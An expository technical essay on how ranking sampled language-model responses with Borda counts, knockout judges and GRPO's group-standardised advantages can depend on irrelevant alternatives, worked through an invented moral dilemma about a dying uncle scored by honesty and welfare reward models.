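# Dependence on irrelevant alternatives when ranking sampled candidate responses

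## Sampled responses, their scores, and what an irrelevant alternative is

A method for ranking options depends on irrelevant alternatives if adding or removing a third option can change the order of two others. People who study voting have argued about this since the eighteenth century. The same problem arises in many systems built on language models, which sample several responses to one prompt, score each against the others, and then either show the user the best one or train the model on all of them. The responses are like candidates in an election, except that they are sampled at random, so another draw would have produced a different set.

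Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many rankings into one, calls the things ranked "alternatives". Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask what the alternatives should be for a language model. They could be every possible response, or probability distributions over responses, but most training methods use a small set of responses that someone wrote by hand or sampled from the model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe such a set as a sample of a much broader space, and note that the number of near-copies of one answer in it reflects sampling and filtering as much as people's preferences.

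### A running case

A user tells a chatbot that an uncle is dying and asks whether to tell him a painful truth about the family. Response A advises telling him, and Response B advises withholding it. Two reward models, which are models that give each response a numerical score, evaluate both. One represents a moral theory centred on honesty, and the other a theory centred on people's welfare. The developers have 0.6 credence in the honesty theory and 0.4 in the welfare theory. They use these numbers as credence weights, which sum to one and determine how much each reward model's scores count.

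An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, built something close to this. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions, and had a language model reason through each one as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who asks about obligations and prohibitions) and as a virtue ethicist. They counted the action the model chose under each framework as the one aligned with that framework. They then trained a small model toward a selected framework with reinforcement learning, and its alignment scores on unseen dilemmas rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. In their evaluation set, the first-listed action was aligned with utilitarianism in 58.5% of dilemmas and with deontology in 74.7%, so the aligned action must differ between the two frameworks in at least 16% of them.

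An and Du considered one framework at a time. The running case applies two frameworks to the same responses, so someone has to decide how to combine them.

### From one prompt to a decision

The policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, first generates a group of G responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method discussed below, used 64 responses per question, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested group sizes from 4 to 128. Suppose G is 4 and the policy generates A, B and two more responses, C and D. C advises asking the uncle how much he wants to know, and D advises hinting at the truth and leaving the rest unsaid.

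Each reward model then scores each response. In this invented example, the honesty model gives A, B, C and D the scores 17, 3, 11 and 9, while the welfare model gives them 0.3, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.9. The developers could multiply these raw scores by the credence weights and add the results, which is the weighted arithmetic mean that *Accounting for Context* (2026) defines for combining ethical theories. A then wins with 10.32, against 7.04 for C. But this result depends heavily on the scores' units. The honesty model's scores are spread ten times as widely as the welfare model's, and multiplying every welfare score by 100 would make B win.

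So the scores need a common scale before anyone combines them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a similar problem for moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty*. Some theories only rank options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. In other theories the size of a gap is meaningful, but there is no shared unit for comparing it with gaps in a rival theory. For example, a rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty and utilitarianism requires it, and there is no obvious way to tell under which theory more is at stake. A reward model always returns a number, which can hide both problems but does not solve them.

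MacAskill and his co-authors borrow their remedies from voting. They treat moral theories as voters and weight each theory's vote by the credence placed in it. For theories that only rank options, they recommend adding up ranks by the Borda rule. For theories whose scores have meaningful gaps but no shared unit, they recommend variance voting, which equalises the spread of each theory's scores. Engineers arrived at nearly the same two methods by a different route, using ranks and standardised rewards.

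Once the scores from different reward models are comparable, the developers weight them and add them to get a total for each response. Best-of-n selection returns the response with the highest total out of n samples and discards the rest. Training uses the totals of every response in the group, including the bad ones.

### The scores defined

The Borda score of a response x is the weighted sum, over reward models, of the number of responses in the group ranked below x:

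$$B(x) = \sum_k w_k \, n_k(x)$$

Here $w_k$ is the credence weight of reward model k, and $n_k(x)$ is the number of responses in the group that score lower than x under that model. Three responses score lower than A under the honesty model and none do under the welfare model, so A's total score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

Other versions of the count differ only in how they assign points. MacAskill and colleagues also subtract the number of responses ranked above x, so that a theory with many ties casts the same total vote as a theory with none; without ties, the final order is the same. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the count to ranked answers from a language model and gives one point for last place instead of zero. The two rankings a over b over c and b over c over a then give 4 points to a, 5 to b and 3 to c. Halpern and colleagues define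 the Borda score as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. This definition makes explicit that the score always depends on some source of rivals, which the plain count leaves implicit.

Ranks throw away the size of gaps. The alternative is to keep the raw rewards and measure them against the group. For a single reward model that gives the responses rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the mean-centred advantage of response i is

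$$r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

and the standardised advantage divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The honesty model's four scores have mean 10 and standard deviation 5, so A has a mean-centred advantage of 7 and a standardised advantage of 1.4. The welfare model's scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and A's standardised advantage under it is −1.4. Standardising removes the difference in units, and with the credence weights A's total is 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.28.

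| Response | Honesty model (raw) | Welfare model (raw) | Weighted raw total | Borda score | Weighted standardised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him | 17 | 0.3 | 10.32 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| B: withhold it | 3 | 1.7 | 2.48 | 1.2 | −0.28 |
| C: ask what he wants to know | 11 | 1.1 | 7.04 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| D: hint at it | 9 | 0.9 | 5.76 | 1.0 | −0.20 |

The winner here depends on how the reward models' scores are combined. A has the highest raw and standardised totals, but C, which both reward models rank second, has the highest Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of the Borda rule, which favours broadly acceptable candidates over those with strong but divided support.

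Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *APR* (2026) calls the mainstream method of its kind, trains the policy using standardised advantages. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. It assigns a response's advantage to every token, or word-piece, in that response. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, a negative one lowers it, and larger advantages have a stronger effect. GRPO also clips the change in each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

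The formula fails when every response in a group earns the same reward, because s is then zero. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Even among mixed groups the spread depends on the policy. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the expected variance within a group of K responses as

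$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,P(1-P)$$

where P is the policy's chance of a correct response. The value peaks at P = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as the policy becomes reliably right or reliably wrong. The yardstick that standardisation applies to a response is therefore partly a fact about the policy that produced its neighbours.

### Two conditions with one name

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is the name of two different requirements, and people have often run them together.

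The economist Kenneth Arrow made the name famous in 1951 with a theorem showing that no method of combining rankings can meet several mild-looking conditions at once. Arrow's condition holds the options fixed and varies the voters' rankings. If each voter keeps the same order between x and y, the combined order of x and y must also stay the same, however the rankings otherwise change. *Arrow's Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how the Borda rule breaks this condition. One voter ranks A, B, C, D and two voters rank B, A, C, D. With four points for first place down to one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still orders A and B as before.

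Menu independence requires that, with the individual rankings held fixed, adding or removing a response never reverses the order of two others. In the running example, an Arrow-style test would keep responses A, B, C and D and replace the welfare model with one that still ranks B above A but scores C differently. A test of menu independence would keep both reward models and add a fifth sampled response.

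Arrow's illustration helped blur the difference. He imagined a candidate who dies after the polls close and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters had ranked the dead candidate. In this example, an option disappears while the rankings stay the same. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, concluded that the example does not illustrate Arrow's condition and suggested that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name for it. Bengt Hansson had argued in 1973 that Arrow confused his condition with another one, though later writers have disputed this.

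Menu independence is the relevant condition for sampled responses because the group changes with every draw, while the reward models stay frozen during scoring. In the 1980s, the philosopher Susan Hurley similarly argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a requirement about what happens when rankings change hardly applies to it. MacAskill and colleagues list among the objections to the Borda rule that it violates Contraction Consistency, a condition on what may happen when the set of options shrinks. Under that rule, a third response can reverse the order of A and B, and whether a good method must prevent this is disputed.

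The two conditions overlap again if the rankings themselves depend on the menu. Blin retells an example from Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who plays safe and orders steak over spaghetti. The diner then hears that the kitchen also has lobster, takes this as a sign of quality, and switches to spaghetti. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot change its ranking of two responses when a third is added, but a scorer that takes the whole list as input might.

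### Three sources of variation

A developer who runs the uncle's case twice may see A win once and B win once. Menu dependence is only one possible reason.

The most obvious source of randomness is generation. A second draw may contain no response that advises telling, or may contain a clumsy version of A that deserves a lower score. In training, this randomness is large enough that *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* repeated every run five times per group size. It is not evidence against menu independence, which concerns the order of two given texts, not whether the policy produces them.

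Noise in the scorer can reverse the ranking of A and B even when the group stays the same, so it is separate from dependence on irrelevant alternatives. The same text can receive different scores on different readings, particularly when the scorer is a language model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model judged moral arguments in pairs to produce its own training reward. The main benefit of a larger judge was fewer "presentation flips", which are verdicts that change with the way the arguments are presented.

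The group effect is the variation in A's advantage that remains when A's text and raw score are both fixed. Suppose the sample contained, instead of D, a response that the honesty model scores at 13. The group's mean would rise from 10 to 11, and A's mean-centred advantage would fall from 7 to 6. Its standardised advantage would fall from 1.4 to about 1.18. GRPO would now reinforce A less, although its text and raw score of 17 are unchanged. Only this kind of variation can break menu independence, but it does not always do so, because subtracting the same mean from the scores of A and B preserves their order.

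To isolate the group effect, a developer can store the raw scores of A and B and redraw only the other responses in the group. This works only if the scorer reads each response alone. If it reads them together, the group already affects the scores, so there are no raw scores to store. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options. Every option added to a question changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival, and the shifts exceeded the noise between repeated runs. Giving each option its own yes/no question removed the effect but lowered accuracy by about nine points.

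## Picking one of n responses by adding up ranks

Best-of-n selection does not depend on irrelevant alternatives when one fixed reward model scores each response alone. The order of two responses x and y depends only on the sign of r(x) − r(y), where r is the reward, so a third response can't affect it. In the running case, the honesty model ranks A first, followed by C, D and B. Deleting D leaves the other scores unchanged, so A still wins. If A is deleted instead, C wins because it was already ahead of D and B. A new sample wins only if it outscores every response already in the group.

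This kind of selection uses only the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model which orders every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its scores.

A selection rule can use several reward models and still keep the protection. The weighted raw total from the running case keeps it because each response's total depends only on that response's own scores (the problem with raw totals was their units). A count of approvals also keeps it. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses such a count as a baseline. Several language-model verifiers each read one response at a time, check one aspect of it, such as logical soundness, and approve or reject it. The response with the most approvals wins.

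The protection can fail when a response earns its score by beating other responses in the group. Two common designs score responses this way, one by running a knockout between pairs of responses and the other by adding up each response's ranks across several reward models.

### Knockouts and cyclic preferences

In a knockout, a judge compares two responses at a time and the loser drops out, until one response is left. Eight responses need seven matches, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. If the judge is transitive, meaning that whenever it ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z, then its top response wins every match it plays. The winner is therefore the same whatever the bracket, and removing a losing response doesn't change it.

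A panel of judges can lack this property even if every member has it. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* illustrates a voting method with eight rankings of three answers, a, b and c. Three rankings put them in the order a, b, c, two in the order b, c, a, and three in the order c, a, b. A majority puts a above b by 6 to 2, b above c by 5 to 3, and c above a by 5 to 3. In a knockout, whichever answer sits out the first match wins the second. Halpern and colleagues call such a pattern of majorities a Condorcet cycle, and note that any rule that picks a single winner has to break the cycle somewhere.

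The running case cannot cycle in this way because the honesty model, with 0.6 of the weight, decides every match. The drawback is that a knockout always returns the response that model ranks highest, and the welfare model's 0.4 has no effect. If each reward model's ranking is transitive, a cycle requires at least three models, none with a majority of the weight.

A single language-model judge can also cycle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare three chatbots' answers to a standard set of instructions, two at a time. Transitivity failed on about 4% of instructions when the chatbots were far apart in quality and about 8% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, it failed on 21 to 23% in both cases. Both judges are now old, and part of the failure came from position bias, a tendency to favour a response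 because of its position in the prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found fewer cycles with a stronger judge. In its pairwise tests, letting the judge reason in writing before its verdict raised accuracy but produced more cycles.

The effect of closeness matters for best-of-n because samples from one policy tend to be closer in quality than answers from three different chatbots. To measure transitivity on such samples, Guan and Du drew eight solutions to each maths, science or chess problem and had Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5-mini compare them on one aspect at a time. Depending on the aspect and the judge, 89 to 98% of triples were transitive. Eight responses form 56 triples, so at a rate of 95%, about three triples per group are cyclic.

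Guan and Du drew five random brackets for each problem to see whether the bracket affected the result. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the accuracy of the solutions selected from GPT-5.2's samples ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% across brackets. On a task that asked for the best chess move, the average quality of the moves selected from Gemini 3.1 Pro's samples ranged from 0.133 to 0.206 pawns. Guan and Du regard this variation as small and explain that most problems have several correct candidates, so another can still win if one is eliminated early. That explanation is less reassuring for moral questions, because replacing A with B changes what the chatbot tells the user about the uncle, whereas replacing one correct solution with another doesn't change accuracy.

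Engineers accept this dependence because comparing two responses is often easier than grading one. *From What to Why* (2025) uses a knockout tournament to cut 5,000 candidate conditions for a chemical reaction to 50, with a panel of AI agents voting on each match. The paper's reason is that absolute scores are hard to calibrate across such different candidates. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a knockout, to select the best of ten responses. On grade-school maths problems, its selections were correct 97.8% of the time, compared with a possible 97.9% for a perfect selector.

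Guan and Du's experiment also shows that comparing responses can improve selection. Their knockout and their approval count used the same aspects and the same verifier models, and the knockout scored higher in all fifteen combinations of model and task, though some of the gaps were within sampling error. With GPT-5.2 on a task about legal chess moves, accuracy was 62% with the approval count and 70% with the knockout. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a purpose-built grader that scored each proof alone did better than both a knockout and a comparison of every pair, at every number of candidates tested. A plausible reading is that comparison helps a judge that grades poorly, and that a good enough grader doesn't need it and can keep menu independence.

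Comparing every pair takes more comparisons than a knockout, but it can guarantee an acceptable winner. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), each response earns a point for every rival it beats, and the one with the most points wins. Suppose that at least one response is acceptable, b are not, and the judge picks the acceptable one in every mixed pair. Each acceptable response then earns at least b points, while an unacceptable one can beat only the other b − 1 unacceptable responses, so the winner is always acceptable. If the judge's preferences among the acceptable responses form a cycle, adding or removing a response can still change which of them wins. The guarantee is therefore useful when there is a right answer to find, but it doesn't help choose between A and B if both are defensible.

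### Rank voting over sampled answers

Self-consistency, a popular way to choose a final answer without a reward model, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the answer they reach most often. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* has each of eight sampled responses rank several answers instead of naming one, and then combines the rankings. The sampled responses are the voters, and the answers are the candidates.

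A small Llama model averaged 62.5% accuracy over six sets of questions with ordinary majority voting and 64.7% with the Borda count. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest answer round by round, reached 65.2%. The best result, 65.8%, came from giving an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Best-of-n with a trained reward model reached 64.0%. A small Qwen model gained more from the Borda count, rising from 60.1% to 64.7%.

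The question fixes the candidate answers in the multiple-choice sets, but in the open-ended sets each response writes its own list, so the candidates depend partly on sampling. This can change which answer wins. For example, if the eight rankings that formed a cycle are scored with two points for first place, one for second and none for last, answer a wins with 9 points, ahead of c with 8 and b with 7. Without b, c would beat a by 5 to 3. Instant-runoff voting eliminates b first and elects c, but without a, b would have beaten c by 5 to 3. Such reversals can occur on individual questions even when average accuracy is higher.

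### A third response reverses the first two

The Borda count can produce a reversal without a cycle, even with only two reward models. When the group contains only A and B, A scores 0.6 because it beats B under the honesty model, and B scores 0.4 because it beats A under the welfare model.

Now the policy generates another response, E. Like B, it advises keeping the truth from the uncle, but it also offers an invented story to tell him. The honesty model ranks the three responses A, B, E. The welfare model ranks them B, E, A.

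| Response | Ranked below it by the honesty model | Ranked below it by the welfare model | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him | 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| B: withhold it | 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| E: withhold it and invent a story | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

B now wins, although both reward models rank E below B and neither has changed its ranking of A and B. A beats one more response under the honesty model, which adds 0.6 to its score. B beats one more under each model, which adds 1.0 in total. B therefore gains 0.4 more than A, which is enough to overcome A's original lead of 0.2.

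The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let w be the credence weight of the honesty model, so that the welfare model has 1 − w. Under the honesty model, the responses ranked below A include everything ranked below B, plus B itself, plus any response between the two. Call the number in between $k_1$, the between-count. A therefore has $1 + k_1$ more beaten rivals than B under that model. Under the welfare model, B has $1 + k_2$ more than A, where $k_2$ is the between-count there. A's Borda score minus B's is then

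$$\Delta = w(1 + k_1) - (1 - w)(1 + k_2)$$

Responses that a model ranks above both A and B, or below both, cancel out. In the example, $k_1$ is 0 and $k_2$ is 1, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. In the original group of four, both models rank C and D between A and B, so the gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, which matches the scores of 1.8 and 1.2 found earlier.

| Where an extra response falls between A and B | Change in A's lead | With w = 0.6 |
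|---|---|---|
| Under the honesty model only | w | +0.6 |
| Under the welfare model only | −(1 − w) | −0.4 |
| Under both models | 2w − 1 | +0.2 |
| Under neither model | 0 | 0 |

So a compromise such as C, which both models place in the middle, helps the side with more credence. A response helps B only if it falls between A and B under the welfare model but not under the other model.

If both reward models ranked A above B, the two terms would add, and no third response could put B ahead. With more reward models, each adds its weight times (1 + its between-count) to A's lead if it ranks A above B, and subtracts that amount if it ranks B above A. A reversal therefore requires that the reward models disagree about A and B and that their between-counts differ enough to outweigh the credences. The economist Eric Maskin reads such counts as evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one option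 to another.

### Near-duplicates

E is nearly a copy of B, with the same basic advice in a slightly worse form. Sampled groups contain many such near-copies because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, so the same substantive answer appears in many wordings.

A slightly worse copy of B sits just below B in both rankings. The welfare model ranks B above A, so the copy falls between them and raises $k_2$ by one. The honesty model ranks A above B, so the copy falls below both and $k_1$ does not change. Each copy moves the gap by 0.4 in B's favour, though it adds no new consideration about what the user should do. Slightly worse copies of A likewise move the gap by 0.6 each in A's favour.

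Copies can also change the overall winner. In the original group of four, C won with 2.0 points and B came third with 1.2. Suppose the policy generates three more responses, all versions of E, and the welfare model ranks them between B and C. B then has 4.2 points, C has 3.8 and A has 3.6. The advice to withhold the truth now wins because the policy produced it four times.

Small differences between copies decide which of them benefits. If the new copy is slightly better than B under both models, it falls between A and B under the honesty model, and B loses 0.6 relative to A. The new copy, however, gains from B what B gained from E. The best-worded version benefits from the others, and best-of-n is meant to find that version. If only strictly lower-scoring responses count, an identical copy of B adds 0.6 to A and nothing to B. If ties count for half a point, the copy also adds 0.5 to B, so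 A still gains 0.1 relative to B.

High credence makes a reversal harder but not impossible. If the honesty model has a weight of 0.9 and ranks A immediately above B, adding eight slightly worse copies of B produces a tie, and adding a ninth puts B ahead. Removing duplicates before counting is an obvious remedy, but only if someone can decide which responses count as duplicates.

### How often a fresh draw reverses the order

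How often a reversal happens depends on what the policy tends to generate. Suppose A and B stay fixed while the policy redraws the rest of the group. Suppose also that each new response has a 0.3 probability of falling between A and B under the honesty model only, a 0.3 probability of doing so under the welfare model only, and a 0.4 probability of doing so under neither.

With w = 0.6 the gap is $0.2 + 0.6k_1 - 0.4k_2$, so B leads when $2k_2$ is greater than $1 + 3k_1$. A group of eight contains six other responses, and B can lead in three ways:

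- No response falls between A and B under the honesty model and at least one does under the welfare model. The probability is 11.4%.
- One does under the honesty model and at least three do under the welfare model. The probability is 11.1%.
- Two do under the honesty model and the other four do under the welfare model. The probability is 1.1%.

Together these give a flip rate of 23.6%. In another 10.4% of groups, one response falls between A and B under the honesty model and two do under the welfare model, which produces a tie. The rates below for 64 and 256 are normal approximations, and the others are exact.

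| Group size | B strictly ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 24% | 10% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% |
| 64 | about 10% | about 1% |
| 256 | about 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The flip rate rises before it falls. With two responses, nothing can cause a reversal, and the first few additions add noise faster than they strengthen A's position. Each extra response raises A's average lead by 0.06, while the standard deviation of the lead is about 0.39 times the square root of the number of extra responses. At 64 responses, the average lead is 3.9 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so reversals are still common. At 256, they are 15.4 and 6.2.

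These rates depend on the assumption that no response falls between A and B under both models, which makes reversals more likely. If every response that fell between them did so under both models, as C and D do, the number between them would be the same under both. A would then always lead B by 0.2 times one plus that number.

### What a larger group cannot remove

As the group grows, the share of responses that fall between A and B under each model settles down to a fixed probability. Write $p_1$ for that probability under the honesty model and $p_2$ for the one under the welfare model. Dividing the gap by the group size G gives

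$$\frac{\Delta}{G} \to w\,p_1 - (1 - w)\,p_2$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two weighted win rates. A response's win rate under one reward model is the probability that it outscores a fresh sample from the policy, and its weighted win rate is the average of these probabilities across reward models, weighted by credence. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score in the same way, but with annotators instead of reward models.

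In the calculation above, both probabilities were 0.3, so the limit was 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06 and larger groups increasingly favoured A. Now suppose $p_1$ is 0.1 and $p_2$ is 0.3, perhaps because the policy often generates responses like E. The limit is then 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06, which favours B. If the two kinds of response still never overlap, B is strictly ahead in 56% of groups of eight, about 94% of groups of 64 and more than 99.9% of groups of 256. Larger groups therefore choose B more consistently, even though the reward model with more credence ranks A higher.

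Drawing more samples therefore removes sampling noise but not the dependence on the policy. Two developers with the same reward models and credence weights could rank the same two texts in opposite orders, however many samples they drew, because their policies generate different competing responses. With w = 0.6, B wins in the limit whenever $p_2$ is more than 1.5 times $p_1$.

A related problem affects leaderboards that rank chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline chatbot. Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed the order of the other chatbots, because the judge's preferences were not fully transitive. When they compared every pair of chatbots and fitted a strength score to each chatbot, the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This method doesn't rely on one baseline, but the scores still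 come from comparisons within a chosen pool of chatbots.

Policy dependence can also enter through the training of a single reward model. Developers usually train one on pairs of responses that annotators have compared, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring x to y rises with the difference in reward, r(x) − r(y). Halpern and colleagues give a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of reward for every response, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly by their Borda scores against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. They also report a proof that this training is not robust to near-duplicates, since adding one can noticeably shift the learned rewards however close it is to the original.

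The reversal in the running case also occurs with reward models. Suppose 60% of annotators rank responses as the honesty model does and 40% as the welfare model does. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of A and B gives A the higher reward, but one fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between each pair of A, B and E gives B the higher reward. After training, each reward model orders A and B the same way in every group it scores, so best-of-n with it is menu independent. However, that order still depends on which responses the annotators saw.

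## Training on one reward standardised within the group

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, but GRPO also uses the sign and size of each advantage. With a single reward model, the other responses in the group can change the signs and sizes of two responses' advantages but can't reverse their order. The effects of these changes don't always average out over many groups.

### The order of two responses

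Two responses x and y in one group share a mean and a standard deviation, so the gap between their advantages is

$$\hat A_x - \hat A_y = \frac{r_x - r_y}{s}$$

Since s is positive whenever rewards differ, the gap always has the same sign as $r_x - r_y$. Other responses can widen or narrow it but can't turn it round, so GRPO with one reward model satisfies menu independence. (This stops being true when developers standardise several rewards separately and add up the results.)

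The order also survives if x and y never appear in the same group. Hold the other G − 1 responses fixed, and put first x and then y in the remaining place. Let d be the reward of the response in that place minus the average reward of the others, and let v be the variance of the others' rewards. Some algebra turns the standardised advantage into

$$\hat A = \sqrt{G-1}\;\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + Gv}}$$

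This never falls as d rises, so the response with the higher reward never gets the lower advantage. The same is true of the average advantage over all possible draws of the other responses. Under the formula, no advantage can exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 2.65 in a group of eight.

### The sign and size of an advantage

Suppose a reward model gives one response 0.6 and another 0.5, and the policy generates two more. The advantages depend on what those two earn:

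| Rewards of the other two | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the 0.6 response | Advantage of the 0.5 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.206 | +1.21 | +0.73 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.158 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

GRPO reinforces both responses in the first group and suppresses both in the second, although their texts and rewards are the same. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so raising one lowers the others. When the rewards in a group are unequal, GRPO therefore always suppresses at least one response, even if all of them are good advice, and reinforces at least one, even if all of them are bad.

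Some of this variation is sampling noise, which shrinks as the group grows. The group's mean and standard deviation approach the policy's average reward μ and standard deviation σ, so the advantage of a response with reward r approaches (r − μ)/σ. This limit still depends on the policy. Training makes the 0.6 response more likely while the policy's average reward is 0.35, but less likely if the average later reaches 0.70. This is reasonable for a method designed to improve on the policy's current behaviour, but it means that a positive advantage does not imply that a response is good.

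Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the standardised advantages unchanged. Rewards of 0.506, 0.505, 0.501 and 0.502 therefore produce the same +1.21 and +0.73 as the first group in the table. A reward model that rates four pieces of advice as almost equal trains the policy as strongly as one that rates them far apart. If its scores contain errors of a few thousandths, most of that training signal is error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

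Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, found a case in which standardising rewards within the group undoes a rule meant to make models more honest. The rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.82 when λ is 4.5. But suppose the policy declines so often that a typical group contains at most one answer. The other responses all earn 0, so v is 0 in the formula above, and the single answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. In a group of eight, these are +2.65 and −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 4.5.

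The penalty now has the same weight as the reward, so the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Training pushes the policy to answer questions on which it has, say, a 70% chance of being right, even though such answers lose points on average under the rule. Che and colleagues prove this and confirm it by exact enumeration. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended threshold.

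### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many training tasks have only two possible rewards, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the share of the group that is correct, the mean reward is p and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

A correct response therefore has the standardised advantage

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

and a wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight this gives:

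| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group of eight responses, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, a correct response has seven times the advantage when it is the only correct one as when it is one of seven. Subtracting the mean alone produces this ratio, giving advantages of 0.875 and 0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the ratio but raises both advantages relative to that of a correct response in an evenly split group. For the lone correct response, the advantage rises from 1.75 to 2.65 times the even-split value.

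*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at the start of a training run with 16 responses per prompt. On physics problems, 48% of responses were correct, and positive and negative advantages were roughly symmetric. On instruction-following prompts, only 16% were correct. Most responses had a small negative advantage, and the few correct ones were extreme positive outliers.

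### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

Training works even though the sign of a response's advantage can change from group to group, because subtracting the group mean does not change the direction in which the policy moves on average.

Let J be the policy's expected reward on a prompt. Training tries to follow the gradient of J, which is the direction in the model's parameters that raises J fastest. For a response y that the policy π generates with probability π(y), the direction that makes y more likely is $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. Weighting each such direction by the response's reward and averaging over samples gives the gradient:

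$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\right]$$

Now subtract a constant b from every reward. This changes the average by b times

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so subtracting the same baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average update. A well-chosen b makes individual updates less noisy.

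The group mean is not quite a constant, because it includes the response's own reward. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, deal with this by rewriting the mean-centred advantage as

$$r_i - \bar r = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\left(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\right)$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. The policy draws those independently of response i, so their average can serve as b. The expected update is therefore the true gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G, which is one half for a group of two and 0.98 for a group of 64. It is shorter than the gradient but points the same way.

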